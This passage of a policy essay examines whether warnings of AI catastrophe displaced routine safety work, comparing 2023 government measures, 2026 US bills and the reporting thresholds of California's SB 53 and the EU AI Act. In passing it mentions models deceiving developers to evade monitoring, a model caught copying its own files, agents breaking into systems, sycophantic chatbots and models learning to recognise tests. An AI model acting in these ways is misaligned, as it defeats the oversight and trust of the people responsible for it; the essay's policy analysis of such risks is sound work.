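Institutions also improve with practice. After the delay over the memory flaw, PHP's security team began changing its rules so that a majority could decide. OpenAI learned that it needed someone with the authority to stop a launch when testers were uneasy, even if the numbers were good. A company facing a possibly deceptive model would need someone with the same authority, probably with more money at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that these habits developed after failures that people survived. That is a fair point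 about the final test, but the habits can still help with the many decisions before it.

The evidence suggests that routine safety work is effective against failures that people can see, describe and measure, provided somebody does it. Nobody knows how much of it will carry over to systems that can outwit their testers. The results so far are too mixed to justify dismissing the work or relying on it.

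### Agreeing on the money and disagreeing on the loss

This uncertainty affects the argument about crowding out more than any gap in the funding records. Imagine that three people look at the same accounts and agree that a company moved $1 million from testing its current models to research on superintelligence. They also agree that a frightening story caused the move, and that the tests would have prevented 10 units of ordinary harm. They disagree about the rest (all the numbers are invented):

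| View of the danger | Harm the tests would prevent | Harm the research will prevent | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures are the main danger | 10 | 0 | loss of 10 |
| Superintelligence is the main danger, and today's fixes won't carry over | 10 | 50 | gain of 40 |
| Superintelligence is the main danger, and today's fixes will partly carry over | 70 | 50 | loss of 20 |

The first person sees the move as the worst kind of crowding out. The second agrees that the story crowded out testing but is glad it did. Grant lists and surveys of worried readers couldn't settle their dispute, because the two already agree about everything such records contain.

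The third person fears superintelligence as much as the second does, but regrets the move even more than the first. Many people who work on AI control and testing hold roughly this view, so fear of catastrophe is a poor predictor of what someone thinks of routine work. Evidence could also shift the argument between the second and third person. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so they could record which repairs still work on the next model, which fail, and which only teach it to recognise the test. A few years of these records would show whether repairs carry over less well as models become more capable, but whether they would carry over to a system that no one can safely test would still be a guess.

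## What governments did after warnings of catastrophe

Governments can require companies to test their models, secure them and report failures, even if donors and managers would prefer otherwise. Warnings of catastrophe might push officials towards such rules or take up the little time that ministers and legislators have for AI. The warnings of 2023 and 2026 give some evidence of which happens more often.

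### Four measures from 2023

People remember the March 2023 letter for its call to pause work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading laboratory paused. The signatories also asked for less dramatic measures, including independent audits, a system for certifying models, watermarks on AI-made content and public money for technical safety research. The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May proposed no remedy.

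Officials mostly supplied testing. These were the main British and American measures that year:

| Measure | Current harms | Testing and security | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises to the White House, July | Labels for AI-made content, research on bias | Testing before release, protection of model weights, a way for outsiders to report flaws | Tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks |
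| President Biden's executive order, October | Discrimination, privacy, workers' rights, errors in hospitals | Companies report their test results and security measures | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Summit at Bletchley Park, November | One of four sessions on risks | Leading companies accept government testing of new models | Three of four sessions on risks |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, November | Research on effects on society | Its main activity | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

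(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

None of the four dealt only with extreme risks. The executive order was the broadest. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their red-teaming had found, and it included rules about nuclear weapons. To address a current harm, Biden also told the health department to work out how hospitals should record clinical errors caused by AI and to design a central repository of incidents that harmed patients.

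The Bletchley summit fits the critics' complaint much better. On the first day, participants discussed risks in four sessions: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable jumps in their abilities, loss of control, and effects on society. The last session had to cover elections, bias and online safety. More than 100 organisations and individuals, many of them from trade unions and civil rights groups, called the summit a missed opportunity and said it left out the people AI already affected. Discussing extreme risks almost certainly left less time for current harms. It took less away from routine safety work, because the summit's main practical result was an agreement on testing.

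It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to these measures. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president plenty more to worry about. If the film influenced Biden, it helped to produce practical measures such as guidelines for red-teaming and a plan to log hospital errors. But his officials also had earlier government work to build on. The government's standards agency had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before either letter, and the White House had set out principles on discrimination and privacy the previous autumn.

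### What lasted

Donald Trump repealed the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it had not finished the rule. The repeal removed the order's protections against discrimination along with its rules on testing. Both were vulnerable because a president had ordered them and Congress had not passed them into law.

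Parts of the order remained in use after it ended. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does California's law. The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it still tests models.

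In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also renamed the AI Safety Institute, calling it the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Crime therefore replaced bias among the current harms the institute would focus on. Kyle made the change a few days after a summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley, at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Kyle seems to have dropped bias because political fashion had changed rather than because of a renewed fear of extinction, which fewer politicians were mentioning by then.

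The institute's daily work is practical, which hardly fits the claim that speculation displaces practice. It publishes free software for testing models, and the results of its hacking exercises helped persuade Britain's cybersecurity agency to call for faster patching in December 2026. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that came a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused that spending. The March letter could have influenced the spending, although ChatGPT's success is at least as likely an explanation.

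### From one thread to three bills

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reported that current Anthropic staff agreed, including Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Marcus reproduced Hubinger's post two days later, when it had 37.2 million views.

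Coxon's thread, like the 2023 statement, did not explain what anyone was supposed to do, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. Within a week, the heads of several AI companies called for development to slow down. Lennard names Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among them.

On 13 September, Schiff (2026) cited that week's warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and favoured independent monitors inside AI companies. A day later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the most drastic proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence enforced by a new government department.

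People worried about different harms also worked together. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a letter to Senate leaders with the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others. They wrote that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Consumer groups were using a catastrophe narrative to ask for routine safety work. But the letter left child safety on chatbots out of its minimum for a federal law, listing it among several further measures that deserved attention.

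By early December Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The FRONTIER Act is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bill from July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft.

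| Provision | Proposals that contain it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by people outside the company | All three | Require routine safety work |
| Incident reporting | SAFE AI outline, July version of FRONTIER | Require routine safety work |
| Written safety frameworks | SAFE AI outline, July version of FRONTIER | Require routine safety work |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against others | SAFE AI | Make careless work expensive |
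| Government power to block a dangerous model | All three | Restrict release |
| Approval before any release | MONITOR | Restrict release, based on evaluation |
| Limits on how fast capabilities or inputs grow | SAFE AI | Restrict development |
| Set levels of human oversight | SAFE AI | Restrict automated development |

All of these measures involve testing, but only the SAFE AI draft would let a regulator limit development itself. The restrictions also depend on this routine work, because an official deciding whether to block a model needs test results. A company that can't sell a model without approval has a strong reason to produce those results.

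The two kinds of rule could still conflict. Hashim and colleagues read the SAFE AI draft as in effect allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The AI agents that repaired deception and sycophancy in small models for under $1,000 each time were also automated researchers. If CAISI applied the oversight rules to them as strictly as to agents that make models more powerful, a measure inspired by fear of superintelligence would make ordinary repairs slower and more expensive.

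Requiring tests also doesn't increase the number of people who can run them. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Several rich companies will need auditors in the same few weeks, and the obvious hires are engineers who already test models elsewhere, so spending on audits will probably rise faster than the amount of testing.

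Most of the SAFE AI measures would take 18 months to start. The delay could help with training evaluators, but the regulator would be asking for staff and money long after Coxon's thread, when public interest may have faded, as it quickly did for repairs in New Orleans.

### The same legislators before and after September

Proposals the same legislators made earlier in the year give a better idea of what the September warnings changed. In March, Jacobs and Beyer wanted companies to disclose how they build, train and test models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). In June, Schiff proposed protections for children who rely on chatbots for emotional support (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). In July, he proposed letting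 AI companies share information about security threats.

The July version of FRONTIER already included much of the routine safety work. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and risk-management frameworks. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that larger developers had more duties. Any developer that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold had to report incidents, but only companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years needed an annual audit.

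The September warnings therefore can't explain why audits and incident reports entered the debate. Stronger measures appeared in these proposals afterwards: licensing, government evaluators inside companies, wide liability and limits on the pace of development. By December none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have partly overridden them. The warnings may have helped bring about these additions, which make testing compulsory in more ways and restrict what companies can build.

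An earlier warning is more directly connected to a bill. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who feared losing control of AI, asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The bill would have CAISI measure over time how well AI systems can develop their successors.

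Bills on current harms were already stuck before Coxon posted anything. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Licensing proposals might still have taken scarce floor time and aides' hours from work on issues such as chatbots for children. But displacement would be easier to believe if one of the 11 bills had been moving towards a vote and then stopped when the licensing proposals arrived.

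### What a developer has to report

Legal definitions can crowd out routine work without anyone debating it. If a law requires companies to report disasters, they may build their whole reporting system around disasters and never record the small failures that engineers could learn from.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

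1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

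SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

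The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents and so, separately, must providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. A code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

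On a plain reading, the two laws would treat these events at the developer of a powerful general-purpose model as follows:

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | Report, under the code of practice |
| An agent enters a health database without permission and hurts nobody | Probably no report | Report if it breaches laws protecting fundamental rights |
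| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably no report | Report |
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | No report | Report only if serious harm follows |
| A test catches a model copying its files, and engineers fix the fault | No report | No report |

The last row matters most for learning. A rule like California's would have covered the TWA crash of 1974 but not the United crew's narrow escape a few weeks earlier, even though a report of that escape could have prevented the crash. Europe's definition also depends mostly on harm.

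California's "single incident" wording excludes harms that are small individually but large in total. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, cheats 150,000 people out of $10,000 each. The total loss is $1.5 billion, but if each fraud counts as a separate incident, each falls far below the threshold. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold in reports since 2022, faster than any other kind. Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, told Booth that harms such as lost privacy and false information are less obvious in any one incident but add up.

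Lowering the reporting threshold would still miss some incidents, because more than a third of those recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. A company can't report a scam if nobody knows that its model wrote the messages.

### Why the line is so high

Fear of catastrophe plainly influenced which events California's SB 53 covers, since weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control are the subjects of catastrophe narratives. The European law grew out of rules on product safety and fundamental rights, so it also covers single deaths and biased decisions. Other American proposals copied California's numbers. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) used the same thresholds of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

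It is much less clear that the same fear explains why a company has to report a stolen model only after somebody is hurt. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which groups worried about extinction supported. It would have required companies to report, within 72 hours, any theft or escape of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. SB 53, the milder bill that followed, requires companies to report a theft only if it results in death or injury.

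A federal draft from June 2026 also shows that legislators can write a law about catastrophe that requires reports of close calls. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in state laws, did not require actual harm. The draft also dropped the words "single incident" from its definition of catastrophic risk, though they were back by July.

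The workload of handling reports partly explains the high threshold for requiring them. Useless reports take up time, as PHP's security team found, and a state emergency office would struggle with thousands of complaints about chatbots. But thefts of a leading model's weights should be rare, so requiring a report of each one would add very little work. Workload is a better reason to limit reports of loss of control, a vague phrase that could cover every agent that ignores an instruction. Requiring an injury at least makes it clear when companies have to report.

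Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the rest. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and a company has reasons to keep a break-in quiet. The clearest recent example of a company trying to set the threshold for government action is Anthropic's draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Safety advocates were furious, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft.

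Framing and lobbying may have worked together here. Once everyone agrees that a law is about catastrophes, a company can sound reasonable asking for a threshold set at catastrophic harm. Many of the people who objected to Anthropic's high threshold also feared catastrophe, which suggests that fear alone doesn't lead to high thresholds. Comparing successive drafts of SB 53 with companies' letters to its sponsors might show who asked for the injury requirement.

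SB 53's high threshold could have crowded out a broader reporting system only if California had been ready to pass one. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots, which will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The legislature evidently had time to address both catastrophic risk and a current harm in the same session. Neither law makes developers report ordinary close calls, and it isn't clear that such a requirement had enough support to pass.

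### Other events in the same months

Both waves of warnings coincided with other events that could have led governments to act even without the warnings. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the March 2023 letter, and millions of people were already using ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, and November's midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress starting in January.

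The politicians give mixed reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer mentions recent incidents and experts' warnings together, while Jacobs talks about models that "break out of test environments". LawAI reports that Trahan backed the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Apart from the experts' warnings, a member of Congress could have had all these concerns without having heard of Coxon.

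Timing can rule out some causes. The Senate draft with a duty of care became public six days after Coxon's thread. Negotiators seldom agree on anything that detailed so quickly, so they had probably started earlier. The MONITOR Act came almost three months after the thread, long enough for the warnings, the incidents and the election to have influenced it. Dated drafts from Senate offices would help show which of them did. If a version from late August already required approval before release, Coxon's thread can't have caused that provision. If that version required only audits and incident reports, the thread remains one of several possible causes.
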